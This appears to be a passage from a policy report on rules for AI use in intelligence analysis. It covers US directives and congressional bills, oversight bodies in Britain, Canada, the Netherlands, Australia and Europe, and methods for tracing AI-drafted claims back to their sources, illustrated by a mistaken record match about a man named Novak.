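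ICD 505 adds the words "or successor documents" to its references to the ethics documents but not to its references to NSM-25, so NSPM-11 does not automatically replace NSM-25 in the directive. Lawyers could dispute whether the old minimum practices still apply, since the DNI made them part of the directive but the text it refers to has been rescinded. The intelligence community's chief AI officer could avoid this dispute by using D.5.b to add restrictions and minimum practices to the risk framework.

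The exception for free public AI makes the gap more serious. Before June 2026, an agency using a free chatbot could skip the audits and the registry but still had to follow the risk rules in D.5.b. The core of those rules came from NSM-25. If that core no longer applies, ICD 505 may impose no specific safeguard on such use until someone replaces it.

The White House also set agencies deadlines for new policies. Within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget had to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A classified annex was due the same day. Within 120 days, by 3 October, the DNI and military officials had to develop a joint strategy for managing AI risk, including baseline security practices, and submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review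 the strategy and the testing methods before publication, and the methods need to be published only "where appropriate". The lack of a public text therefore does not show that an agency missed its deadline.

Once the new guidance exists, the heads of intelligence agencies must align their policies with it and review them every year. This could produce a new ICD 505, and the DNI can also change the duties that do not now depend on other policies. ODNI's *ICD 505* has already been amended quickly once. The version Haines signed gave the community's diversity chief a role in dealing with unintended bias. After President Trump repealed the diversity order behind that role, a technical amendment removed the role but left the references to NSM-25, which was still in force.

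The ethics principles are in a stronger position than the AI Framework because they predate NSM-25 by years and do not depend on it. DNI John Ratcliffe approved them during the first Trump administration to guide how agencies develop and use AI, as Trajectory Magazine's *The Principles of AI* reported.

The intelligence community's public website has not clarified the position. In July 2026 it still listed the AI Framework, rescinded a month earlier, alongside the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. By November the site had renamed the rescinded document the "SI Framework" and the other the *Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. The new names follow an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications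 and policy documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new term covers the same technologies. Being listed on a web page does not bring a rescinded framework back into force, and the new names may only mean that someone replaced the words throughout the site.

### Competing readings of NSPM-11

The administration presents NSPM-11 as a way to remove bureaucracy without giving up accountability. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and says it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. Commanders, directors and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use and civil liberties. The memorandum also directs agencies to adopt reliable and controllable systems, where controllability means being able to monitor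 and correct a system's operation.

EPIC objects that agencies no longer have concrete steps for meeting these aims. It accuses the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. It also criticises the memorandum for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because these protections extend to US persons who are not citizens. The distinction matters for a tool that links records about people, because green-card holders in its data are legally protected too.

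*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is less critical of the memorandum. It consists of separate essays by two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He approves of the planned testing methods and test range, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy, which keeps the principle that humans stay responsible. He doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

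For intelligence analysis, Horowitz is right about the general principle, and EPIC is right that detail is missing. NSPM-11 and ICD 505 both hold people accountable, but the White House stresses commanders and agency heads, while ICD 505 names intelligence personnel as a whole. Knowing that an agency head is accountable does not help a reviewer find out who checked the match between the Novaks. NSPM-11 also does not require anyone to trace statements to sources, label AI-generated analysis or audit tools after deployment. ICD 505 imposes those duties, so the coming revision of agency policies matters more for analysts than most of the memorandum's text.

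NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help auditors, because a vendor could otherwise update a model between two assessments, and an auditor who repeated the first assessment would be testing a different model. But the memorandum also orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors quickly, which will give auditors more systems to check.

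Nguyen and Horowitz both see a role for Congress. Nguyen wants lawmakers to put the memorandum's assurance and accountability mechanisms into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, arguing that the executive should not set that limit alone. Horowitz adds that a human accountability framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

### What Congress has already enacted

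Congress passed the main statute, section 3334m of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, in 2022 and expanded it in 2023. The statute makes the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) responsible for AI policy in the intelligence community. The policies must be consistent with the community's AI ethics principles or any successor guidance, and with any other principles the DNI develops on matters such as documentation and auditability. Only Congress can remove this duty, unlike requirements in a presidential memorandum, which a president can rescind.

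The 2023 amendment gave the DNI a year to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models. Congress suggested topics for these guidelines, including how agencies should audit models "as necessary" and which documents an auditor should receive, but required none of them. The DNI must also set minimum documentation requirements for AI from outside suppliers, and standards for documenting synthetic or augmented training data. These policies were due by 22 December 2024. Less than four weeks later, Haines signed ICD 505, which cites the statute as one of its authorities.

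Section 3334m mostly instructs the DNI to write rules and leaves their content to the DNI. If a future DNI withdrew ICD 505, the statute would still require guidelines for evaluating models and minimum standards for documentation, but it would not require agencies to audit their tools, label AI-generated reports, trace a sentence to its source or let an analyst reject a finding.

Section 6602 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, covers how the intelligence community develops and uses AI. The current version of section 3334m requires the community's chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards and secure testing environments, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, an unofficial copy with a summary. Each intelligence agency must also name its own chief AI officer. ICD 505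 had already created these posts, but the DNI can no longer abolish them by changing the directive.

Section 6603 applies the intelligence community's AI policies to publicly available models that run in classified environments. This matters because ICD 505 makes an exception for free public AI. An agency might download a free model, run it unmodified on a secret network and claim the exception, even though analysts would be giving it classified reports.

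Other sections concern ICD 203 and don't mention AI. Under section 6306, training on analytic standards must be a separate course that teaches staff how to report bias, politicisation or a lack of objectivity. The annual report on such complaints must list each intelligence product that someone referred to ODNI's analytic ombudsman or another designated official. Section 6305 requires surveys of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity. An analyst could also use the complaint process for an AI-drafted assessment if she thinks the tool presented a single explanation at the expense of alternatives.

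### What the fiscal 2027 bill would add

The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, S. 4615, went onto the Senate calendar on 20 May 2026, sixteen days before President Trump signed NSPM-11. The bill has no legal force unless both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. The version on the calendar still needed editing because it would add two unrelated sections to the National Security Act, both numbered 1115.

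Section 603 of the Senate's bill would write the ICD 203 standards into law for all-source products, which are assessments or updates that draw on several types of intelligence. The DNI could add to the standards but not contradict them. Most products would need a section explaining their tradecraft, including the sources, uncertainties and alternatives. Agencies would also have to measure how well they meet the standards and use the results to evaluate individual performance.

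The duty to explain tradecraft would not apply to products of fewer than 300 words or to those for the President's Daily Brief. An AI summary could easily stay below 300 words and so reach customers without that explanation. It would still have to meet the underlying standards, but readers would find it harder to tell whether it did.

Section 703, which deals with AI directly, orders the intelligence community's chief AI officer to study whether agencies should identify information that AI generated or materially modified, and how to preserve that identification as the information moves through the system. It requires only a study, whereas ICD 505 already requires notice to recipients. The study could still be useful, because a watermark on a report does little good if an analyst copies one sentence into another document without the mark.

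The longest part of section 703 of the U.S. Senate's bill is about agents. The bill defines an agentic system as one that chooses actions to reach a goal and can carry them out directly on information systems, data or outside services. It excludes systems that only give a person information or advice. A tool that suggests the three Novaks are one man is therefore not agentic, but a tool that chooses to join their records and does so in the database meets the definition.

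Within a year, the DNI would have to review whether the intelligence community's systems for managing identity and access can handle AI agents. The review would have to cover how agents identify themselves as non-human, which clearances they may use and whether investigators can trace each action to the cleared person for whom the agent acted. Until the review is complete, the DNI could not let departments outside the community use its information in their own agents. The ban would not apply to the DIA's plan to connect older datasets to AI models as long as only intelligence agencies used the connection.

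After the review, the DNI would have to issue guidance on agents and consider including several controls, such as logs of every action and its inputs, continuous monitoring, and ways to reverse unauthorised or harmful actions. Reversal would help with a bad merge or an overwritten report, but only after the damage. Because the DNI would only have to consider these controls, the DNI could omit some and still comply. Even so, this provision comes closer than any in ICD 505 to a rule on what software may do to data.

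Under section 705, the DNI would tell the congressional intelligence committees about novel uses of AI before agencies adopt them. The first report would be due 90 days after enactment, with another every 180 days until the section expires in October 2032. Each would cover uses that an agency is considering for the following year, including the risks, the safeguards and the tests still to run. A use counts as novel in any of three cases:

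- It does not appear in the agency's inventory of AI uses.
- It breaks a restriction in that inventory.
- The executive branch's own policies class it as high-impact.

These reports would be classified, and the committees would be notified but would have no veto. The drafters could hardly have foreseen in May that the framework identifying high-impact uses for national security would lose its force in June. What agencies must report as high-impact uses would therefore depend on how the executive branch now defines them.

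The U.S. Senate committee set its strictest demands for targeting with lethal effects. Section 706 would require a label on AI output that goes into intelligence useful for such targeting. The label would have to name the system or model, describe the task it performed and give a contact who can answer questions about its data and performance. It would have to stay visible to anyone who later handles the data on the intelligence community's systems. If the label gave the task as "matching of personal records", a reader of the Novak sentence would have a reason to ask how the tool had identified him. But the rule would not apply to most of the economic, political and diplomatic analysis that agencies produce.

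Section 702 would order a review of the policies and workflows behind intelligence for lethal targeting. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's most senior assessments, would study how frontier models could introduce errors, identify where and why each error occurs, and propose ways to catch them. The DNI would have to report to Congress which AI tools are used in this work, how much autonomy they have, and whether a person must review their output before it is distributed. Section 702 would not itself require human approval.

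The bill would also remove an office that ICD 505 relies on. Section 303 would repeal the law that establishes the intelligence community's chief data officer. ODNI assigned that officer to set minimum standards for documenting training data and to help prepare guidance on AI that handles information about US persons. Section 3334m would still require the documentation standards, so the DNI would have to find someone else to write and maintain them.

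## What do oversight bodies in other countries require?

Outside the United States, most of the binding rules on analysis tools come from surveillance and privacy laws that barely mention AI. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Australia have published nothing on AI in intelligence as detailed as ICD 505. They rely more on independent bodies with legal powers to approve or inspect what agencies do with data. These bodies have much more say over how an agency obtains, keeps and searches data than over how a tool should reach a conclusion.

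### How oversight reaches a tool

Oversight can begin before an agency has any data. To intercept messages or hold a large dataset, an agency usually needs a warrant, and it must explain why the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. In several countries, a judge or other independent person must then approve the warrant. That person reviews a request for data, which may include few details about the software that will later analyse the data. In the Novak case, an agency could have obtained all three reports lawfully without anyone outside the agency considering whether they were about the same man.

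Inspectors later check a sample of cases to see whether the records justify what the staff did. A sample can reveal a bad habit, such as approving matches without opening the reports, but it will miss most individual mistakes.

Inspectors also need access to documents and systems, and ministers do not always grant it. In 2023 the British Foreign Secretary withheld documents from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of covert powers in the UK. This was the first such refusal by any public authority, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The Commissioner challenged the refusal and got the documents in September 2024.

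Inspectors gain little from access to material they do not understand. After an organisation reported a major breach of its internal data-handling policies, IPCO formed a multidisciplinary team to deal with it. Oversight bodies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) discussed this approach at a meeting in 2024, according to the office of Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS, 2025).

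Rules on retaining and examining data affect a tool's design most directly. If an agency must delete a dataset by a certain date, its engineers need to know which copies, search indexes and graphs contain the data. If an analyst may search only for an approved purpose, the tool has to prompt for the purpose and record it.

### The Investigatory Powers Act and automated examination

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs how British agencies intercept communications, hack equipment and hold bulk personal datasets, which cover many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agency. For the most intrusive powers, the Act requires a "double lock", in which a minister issues the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) approves it.

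Under a warrant for bulk data, an analyst may select material for examination only for the operational purposes given in the warrant, and each selection must be necessary and proportionate. The government's code of practice on interception also calls for staff to record why they need access before they examine bulk material, and for audits of those records. An auditor could therefore find out why an analyst searched for Jan Novak, but the code does not require a record of why the tool matched three reports to him.

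The Act describes examination as people reading, looking at or listening to material. This made sense when software only filtered messages and a person read the rest. A language model can summarise a thousand messages, of which the analyst may open three. Lawyers could argue about whether the agency has examined the other 997, although the summary may reveal something about everyone who wrote them. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) studied the privacy intrusion that arises when UK agencies use automated analytics on data they have collected under legal powers.

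The UK Parliament relaxed some of the rules on datasets in 2024. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) had examined a Home Office proposal for a "light touch" regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Verdict's *UK intelligence agencies pressuring UK government towards relaxing AI regulations*, citing a Guardian report, says the intelligence agencies had lobbied for lighter rules on such data, which they could use to train AI. Part 7A of the amended Act contains the lighter regime, and Part 7B covers datasets that stay with an outside organisation while an agency examines them.

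A collection of press articles, including the one about Professor Novak, might qualify for the lighter regime, but a database of shipping invoices probably would not. The law classifies each dataset by how much privacy people can expect in it, but a tool that combines the two can reveal something about the professor that neither reveals alone.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also normally bars the intelligence services from making entirely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. There are exceptions, for instance where another law authorises the decision, and the services can claim a national security exemption. The
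restriction probably would not cover the draft about Novak anyway, because an analyst makes the final decision, however little she checks.

### What IPCO asks about AI

IPCO began asking about AI systematically only recently. In March 2025 it published its "scope of interest", which inspectors use as a basis for discussion during visits. Its main concern is whether AI increases the number of people an authority can investigate and how it changes the intrusion on privacy, including that of people who are not targets (IPCO, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, raised the same concern at a conference that year. IPCO says inspectors now also use a framework to identify which uses of AI fall within its oversight.

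These questions are about privacy more than accuracy. IPCO would take an interest in a tool that wrongly treated two Novaks as one person if the agency then obtained the professor's telephone records. If the agency only wrote a false sentence about him, it might not have broken any rule in the Act. IPCO's error figures count breaches of the rules on covert powers, so they can't show how often a tool produces a wrong conclusion. None of the errors that authorities reported in 2024 met the definition of a serious error, and four did in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

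IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of experts that the Act set up to advise the Commissioner, has also written the *AI Assessment Framework*, a guide to judging whether an AI model is proportionate. It contains questions for each stage of a model's life, from the original idea through development and operation to the use of its results. The last stage matters most for analysis, because a model that is good at suggesting possible matches may be a poor basis for a statement of fact. The guide is not IPCO policy and does not replace the Act's legal test of proportionality, so an agency could ignore it without breaking the law.

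The Commissioner has limited resources for this oversight. IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities, including police forces and local councils as well as the intelligence agencies, and carried out 393 inspections in 2024. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before, although Parliament had given it new duties such as overseeing Parts 7A and 7B. IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. It also complained that authorities manage intercepted material on outdated IT systems with no coherent plan to replace them. An inspector who wants to trace an AI output back to an intercepted call may have to start in one of these systems.

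The agencies have published little. A 2021 GCHQ paper on AI ethics presented the technology as a support for human analysts and committed the agency to fairness, transparency and accountability. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote in the Financial Times that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find important items in large amounts of data, and were training it to test the security of their own operations. Their article does not include the names of the tools MI6 uses, the data it uses them on or their error rates.

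### Privacy International's case against the Act

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the British campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, argues that the Act "leaves serious gaps which can undermine rights". The group examined how intelligence agencies use AI and how the law regulates it, and concluded that the agencies probably use it to translate, summarise, analyse sentiment, profile people and pick out important information. It also found that they can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, which leaves more of the regulation to an Act written before the current tools existed.

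Privacy International had to infer much of the first part of its report from the little that is public, from what agencies in other countries do and from what the available tools can do. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, its article accompanying the report, mentions leaked documents, procurement notices and statements by agency heads. For example, the British government gave a fund for national security technology an extra £330 million over four years, and the agencies reportedly store data with Amazon. This is evidence that the agencies have money and computing capacity, but it doesn't show that analysts at MI5, the domestic security service, use AI profiles of people, so Privacy International mostly says "likely" or "appear".

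The legal argument depends less on guesswork, since anyone can read the Act. One gap is that no provision requires a tool to show a match such as the one between the Novaks, or the grounds for it. Privacy International recommends making existing safeguards more effective and banning some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. A ban on automated decisions would have the same weakness as the rule in the Data Protection Act unless it also covered cases in which a person approves whatever the software proposes.

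The accompanying article goes further, saying that UK agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". That seems too strong, because the Act limits what analysts may examine, and judges and inspectors enforce those limits. But the limits apply to data, and few of them were designed for what a model infers from it.

The government has not published a direct reply. A week after the report came out, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, defended the Act in general terms in *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference* (Jarvis, 2026). He said it had "stood the test of time" and had brought rigorous safeguards and greater transparency. He described the Commissioner as "no rubber stamp" and said the Commissioner's office checks that every use of the powers is necessary, proportionate and lawful. EconoTimes reports that he also thought the legal framework needed continued review as AI and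 other technologies change.

This does not answer Privacy International's main objection that an agency could comply with the Act and still use AI in harmful ways. Anderson, the government's own reviewer, assumed in 2023 that the Act would need a complete redesign in the 2030s because of advances in AI, according to Verdict. Privacy International wants changes sooner, and it has the better argument on timing if the agencies are adopting these tools as fast as their leaders say.

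### Canada: approval first, findings still to come

In Canada, intelligence agencies need approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, before they begin certain activities. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examines activities afterwards and makes recommendations, which the agencies do not have to accept.

In Canada, an agency can't proceed with a planned activity until the Intelligence Commissioner approves it, which gives him more direct power than most inspectors. He reviews whether a minister's reasons are reasonable, but he does not test software. In 2025 he reviewed 14 authorisations, the most in a year since the post was created in 2019, according to his office's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026). Nine concerned the signals intelligence agency and five the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS).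 He approved 13 in full and one in part, because the minister had not explained how some otherwise unlawful acts would comply with the law or affect institutions such as universities and the press. He also made 33 remarks on legal and factual problems that did not affect his decisions.

Canada's rules on CSIS datasets bear more directly on how a tool is designed. CSIS must limit access to designated employees, record the details of searches and their results, and check at random whether staff followed the rules. If the invoice about Jan Novak came from such a dataset, a reviewer should be able to find the search that produced it. The rules do not require a record of how a model then used the invoice to write a sentence.

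NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers national security and intelligence activities in general. The review was still in progress in December 2025, and NSIRA has not published findings. Canada has strong rules on data, but it will have no public independent assessment of how its agencies use AI until NSIRA publishes.

### The Netherlands and its neighbours

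The Netherlands' Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 allows the Dutch civilian and military services to compare datasets automatically, search them with profiles and look for patterns, but forbids them to take measures against a person solely because of the results. If a tool identified Professor Novak as a buyer of controlled valves, a Dutch service could not act against him on that basis alone. It could still open an ordinary inquiry, and the match might influence what the investigators look for.

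The same act requires data that the services process to carry either an indication of reliability or a reference to the document or source it came from. This is close to the first requirement in the Novak case but weaker, because a service could mark the draft about the professor "reliability unknown" and leave out the source. The act also makes the heads of the services responsible for the quality of data processing, including the algorithms and models they use.

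In the Netherlands, an independent panel called the TIB reviews ministers' permission for the most intrusive powers before the intelligence services use them. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) then checks what the services do. Under a temporary law that took effect in 2024 for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes, some of the checking moved from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can order the services to stop. The change suits software that learns or changes during an operation, since a panel that approves it at the start cannot know how it will behave later.

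The CTIVD's most relevant investigation, published in 2022, examined tools for automated open-source research. It reported that the services were using commercial products that search huge collections of personal data, and that they had not assessed the risks well enough beforehand. The CTIVD considered the general power to consult open sources too weak a legal basis for such tools and called for better safeguards in law. The investigation predates the spread of language models, but the finding applies to them too, because "open source" refers only to where the data came from, not to how much a tool can deduce by combining it.

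France separates detection from identification. Its services may run algorithms on communications metadata (information such as who contacted whom, and when) to find signs of certain threats, but the algorithms may not reveal whose data it is. To identify anyone they flag, the services need separate permission from the prime minister, who decides after an opinion from the oversight commission, the CNCTR. An analyst thus has to justify moving from a pattern to a named person, a step that the tool in the Novak case took without notifying anyone. The CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) concluded that the services' activity remained under control in 2024, but that the most intrusive techniques were becoming more common, and the collection of data from computers had more than doubled in five years.

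In November 2018 the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland warned that intelligence services exchange data across borders while each overseer can examine only its own country's part. They wanted to share more information with each other. Their statement, the best-known joint statement by European oversight bodies, does not deal with AI, but AI makes the warning more serious. Suppose a Dutch service sends the source's report to a Danish service, whose tool attaches it to the professor and sends the result back. The Dutch service might mistake the result for independent confirmation, and neither country's inspectors could see the whole path.

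### Australia: a review on the agencies' own account

Australia has published the broadest review of AI by an intelligence oversight body, although it is now more than two years old. *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024) covers six intelligence agencies. Between January and April 2024, the office of Christopher Jessup, then the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, sent each agency written questions and followed up where it needed more information.

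Jessup found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, and saw no need for a fuller inquiry. The agencies mostly used AI to sort and correlate large amounts of data for human analysts. None used it to act or decide autonomously, though a few wanted to explore systems with more autonomy. Some had set up ethics boards or used AI to monitor and audit other AI. Jessup named biased data as the most prominent risk and also warned of automation bias.

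He made three recommendations:

- Agencies should keep improving their governance and approval processes for AI and the data behind it.
- They should take opportunities to make AI systems more transparent and easier to audit, especially if the systems gain autonomy.
- They should keep talking to policymakers so that new laws on AI fit, and do not prevent, intelligence work.

The last recommendation is unusual for an overseer because it encourages the agencies to protect their own freedom of action. Jessup's reason was that most AI rules are written for services that deal openly with citizens, and these rules do not always suit secret work.

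The favourable findings deserve some caution. Jessup's report describes questions and answers but doesn't mention any test of a tool or sample of its outputs. An agency that did not know its software was merging records could have answered honestly and still misled him. The findings also date from before AI agents were common. The Inspector-General has strong legal powers to obtain documents and question staff, so a later inquiry could go deeper.

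New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security published *Global AI frameworks and regulation* in preparation for a second report on the country's own services. It surveys national and international rules and public information on how agencies use AI.

### Two legal limits in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and allow effective human oversight. These requirements would suit an analysis tool, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whoever uses the system, including a private contractor working for an intelligence service.

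The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that sells the same link-analysis tool to an intelligence service and a police force must meet the Act's requirements for the police version. The intelligence service may then get logs and controls that it had no legal duty to demand, a benefit that agencies do not get when they build their own tools.

Despite the exclusion, the European Convention on Human Rights still binds the intelligence services of Council of Europe members, including Britain. In *Big Brother Watch v the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required "end-to-end safeguards" for bulk interception, with independent authorisation at the start and supervision and review afterwards. It held that the intrusion grows as the process moves from collecting messages to examining them. This reasoning could apply to AI that analyses intercepted messages,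 though the judgment sets no technical standard for such tools.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has looked more closely at software that links records, but in a case about the police. On 16 February 2023 it ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let officers analyse stored data automatically to prevent crime. Hesse's police used a platform based on software from the American company Palantir. The laws allowed officers to link people, groups, places and objects, much as the tool does with Jan Novak.

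The court held that such analysis interferes with people's rights even when the police already hold the data lawfully, because combining it can produce new knowledge about a person. How serious the interference is depends on the type and amount of data and on the method. A simple comparison of a few records is less serious than an open-ended search through everything the police have, and the court saw particular risks in self-learning systems. Serious interference requires at least a sufficiently specific danger to an important interest, such as someone's life or freedom. The two laws allowed almost unlimited analysis on weaker grounds. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its provision, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

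The judgment does not set rules for Germany's intelligence services. The court has often accepted lower thresholds for them, partly because they cannot arrest people or search homes as the police can. The judgment's main argument still applies to intelligence analysis. The right to hold the invoice, the source's report and the press article does not automatically include the right to combine them into a profile of one man.

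The table compares the four countries with the most relevant rules. "Law" means that a legal duty covers at least part of the requirement, but not necessarily every output of an AI tool.

| Country | Traceability | Human review | Access limits | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Official code for reasons to examine bulk data; no specific rule for AI statements | Law, with exceptions | Law | Law |
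| Canada | Law for searches of CSIS datasets; no specific rule for AI statements | No specific public rule for AI output | Law for CSIS datasets | Law |
| Netherlands | Law, but a reliability mark can replace the source | Law, for measures against a person | Law | Law |
| Australia | Recommendation by Jessup | Agency policy | Law on information about Australians, plus agency policy | Law |

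## How can a statement be traced back to its sources?

Readers can trace a statement if its author records which sources it depends on and how to find them. US intelligence analysts do this with numbered endnotes, under a directive that dates from 2007. AI tools need a more detailed record, because they may translate, extract and rewrite a passage before an analyst sees it.

### What a citation must contain

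ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, better known as ICD 206, is the binding US directive on citing sources in finished intelligence. The current version, from 2015, requires an endnote each time the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. Those parts include alternative hypotheses and confidence levels as well as main judgments. The endnote must say who produced the information and when, and must contain a unique identifier for the source. It should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so in the Novak case the analyst should cite the human source's report rather than a tool's summary of it.

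Where the quality of a source matters to a judgment, analysts must also describe it in a source descriptor, a short account of, for example, the source's access, motives or possible bias. For intelligence reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the report itself, and if they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. A model that shortens "an untested source with indirect access" to "a source" would break this rule unless someone noticed.

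ODNI also "strongly encourages" a source summary statement but does not require one. The statement assesses all the sources together, including which ones matter most to the key judgments and which corroborate or contradict each other.

Many AI tools print a "Sources" list of every document they retrieved, which does not satisfy ICD 206. Under the directive, analysts may list background reading separately if they explain why it is there, but they may not put it among the endnotes that support the analysis, or list it only to show how widely they searched.

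The directive covers only the types of finished product that agencies have placed on a central list. In an emergency, an agency may issue a product without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The directive does not cover a summary that a tool writes for one analyst, even if she later bases an assessment on it.

### Public data, commercial data and AI services

In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public and commercial information. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research notes in a guide to the new standard that it also covers AI services, which the old one did not mention.

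If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and how anyone has changed or added to it. This could matter in the Novak case, since shipping invoices rarely give a birth year. A data broker may have supplied the invoice and added "born 1979" from another database. The link between the invoice and the professor would then depend on the broker's addition, and an endnote reading "shipping invoice" would not show this.

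Analysts who use AI must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Mason for a company that sells open-source intelligence software, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names the platform and quotes the whole prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said that analysts can now cite an AI's answers, judgments or scores, along with how the system determined them.

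The prompt helps an auditor, but it is not evidence for the claims in the answer. For example, a request for citations from National Geographic does not show that the model supplied real ones. Pangea Research compares a model's training data to a human source's access to information. This comparison is too generous to the model, because a case officer can ask a source how he learned a buyer's name, while a model cannot reliably report which text a phrase came from. It would be safer to cite the original reports for the facts and mention the model only to explain how it processed them.

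Citations can also outlast their sources. Under ICD 206, agencies must keep a record of changeable or short-lived sources, such as web pages and chat transcripts, for at least a year. But the finished products often stay on file permanently, as MeriTalk notes in its account of the 2024 standard. An AI answer needs to be recorded just like a web page, because running the prompt again may produce different text.

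### From a passage to a claim

No US rule specifies how software should connect a sentence to its evidence. A developer who wants every statement to be traceable can do it in four steps:

1. **Fix the passage.** When a report enters the system, the program stores a copy that nobody can edit. It gives each passage an identifier made up of the document, the version and the position of the text. It also stores a hash, a short code computed from the text, which will no longer match if anyone alters a word.
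2. **Link each claim.** The program splits a draft into claims that can each be true or false on their own, and the model must attach passage identifiers to each. The program rejects identifiers that do not exist and flags claims that have none.
3. **Record each transformation.** Every translation, extraction or summary becomes a new item with a link to the text it came from. Suppose the human source's report was in German and the translation turned an enquiry about valves into a purchase. A reviewer can find this mistake only by getting back to the German.
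4. **Carry restrictions forward.** Each passage keeps its classification and its limits on who may see it, and any text derived from it inherits them until an authorised person decides otherwise.

The second step requires more than one endnote per sentence. "Professor Novak buys valves for a weapons programme" contains three claims: that a Jan Novak bought the valves, that he is the professor in the press article, and that the valves are for a weapons programme. A single endnote at the end of the sentence would appear to cover all three, but the source's report supports only the first.

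Secrecy restrictions can make a statement harder to trace, because a citation may itself reveal a secret. ODNI lets analysts leave out parts of an endnote that would make it more highly classified than the main text, as long as enough remains to find the source on an authorised system. In a less classified copy, the endnote may contain only a standard identifier, so a reader without clearance can see that a source exists but cannot open it. Agencies remove the sourcing altogether from products for public release.

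### The Novak sentence in PROV

Different programs may carry out the four steps, so they need a common format for the record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one in 2013 under the name PROV. Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, use a version called PROV-O, which expresses the model as an ontology, a formal vocabulary that software can process. It has three main classes:

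- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document, a database or an assertion. This is broader than the meaning of the word in intelligence tools.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Translating a report is an activity.
- An agent is responsible for an activity or an entity. It can be a person or a program, including one far simpler than an AI agent.

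The history of the Novak sentence would look like this, if the source's report was in German:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Source's report in German | Source's report in English | Translation program |
| Extraction | English report, invoice, press article | Three records of a "Jan Novak" | Extraction program |
| Matching | The three records | One record of one man | Matching program |
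| Drafting | The single record and the three reports | "Professor Novak buys valves for a weapons programme" | Language model, instructed by the analyst |

A reviewer who reads the table from the bottom up will find the matching step, which ordinary endnotes would leave out, and can ask what justified it.

She would learn less about the weapons programme. The table lists three reports that the model used to produce the sentence, so every word seems to come from them. PROV records what went into a step, but it does not test whether the output follows from the input. Friedman and colleagues also treat each program's action as a single step, without looking inside it. To expose the invented phrase, the developer has to record the sentence's three claims as separate entities. The claim about the weapons programme would then have no link to a report.

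### When a citation does not support the claim

A citation can fail even if the document exists and the link works. The cited passage may be on the right subject but support only a weaker claim, or it may contradict the claim. ICD 206 covers part of this problem by requiring that a source's relevance either be clear to a reader who opens it or be explained in the text. Software can easily check that an identifier leads to a stored passage. Checking that the passage supports the claim is harder because a person or another model has to compare their meanings.

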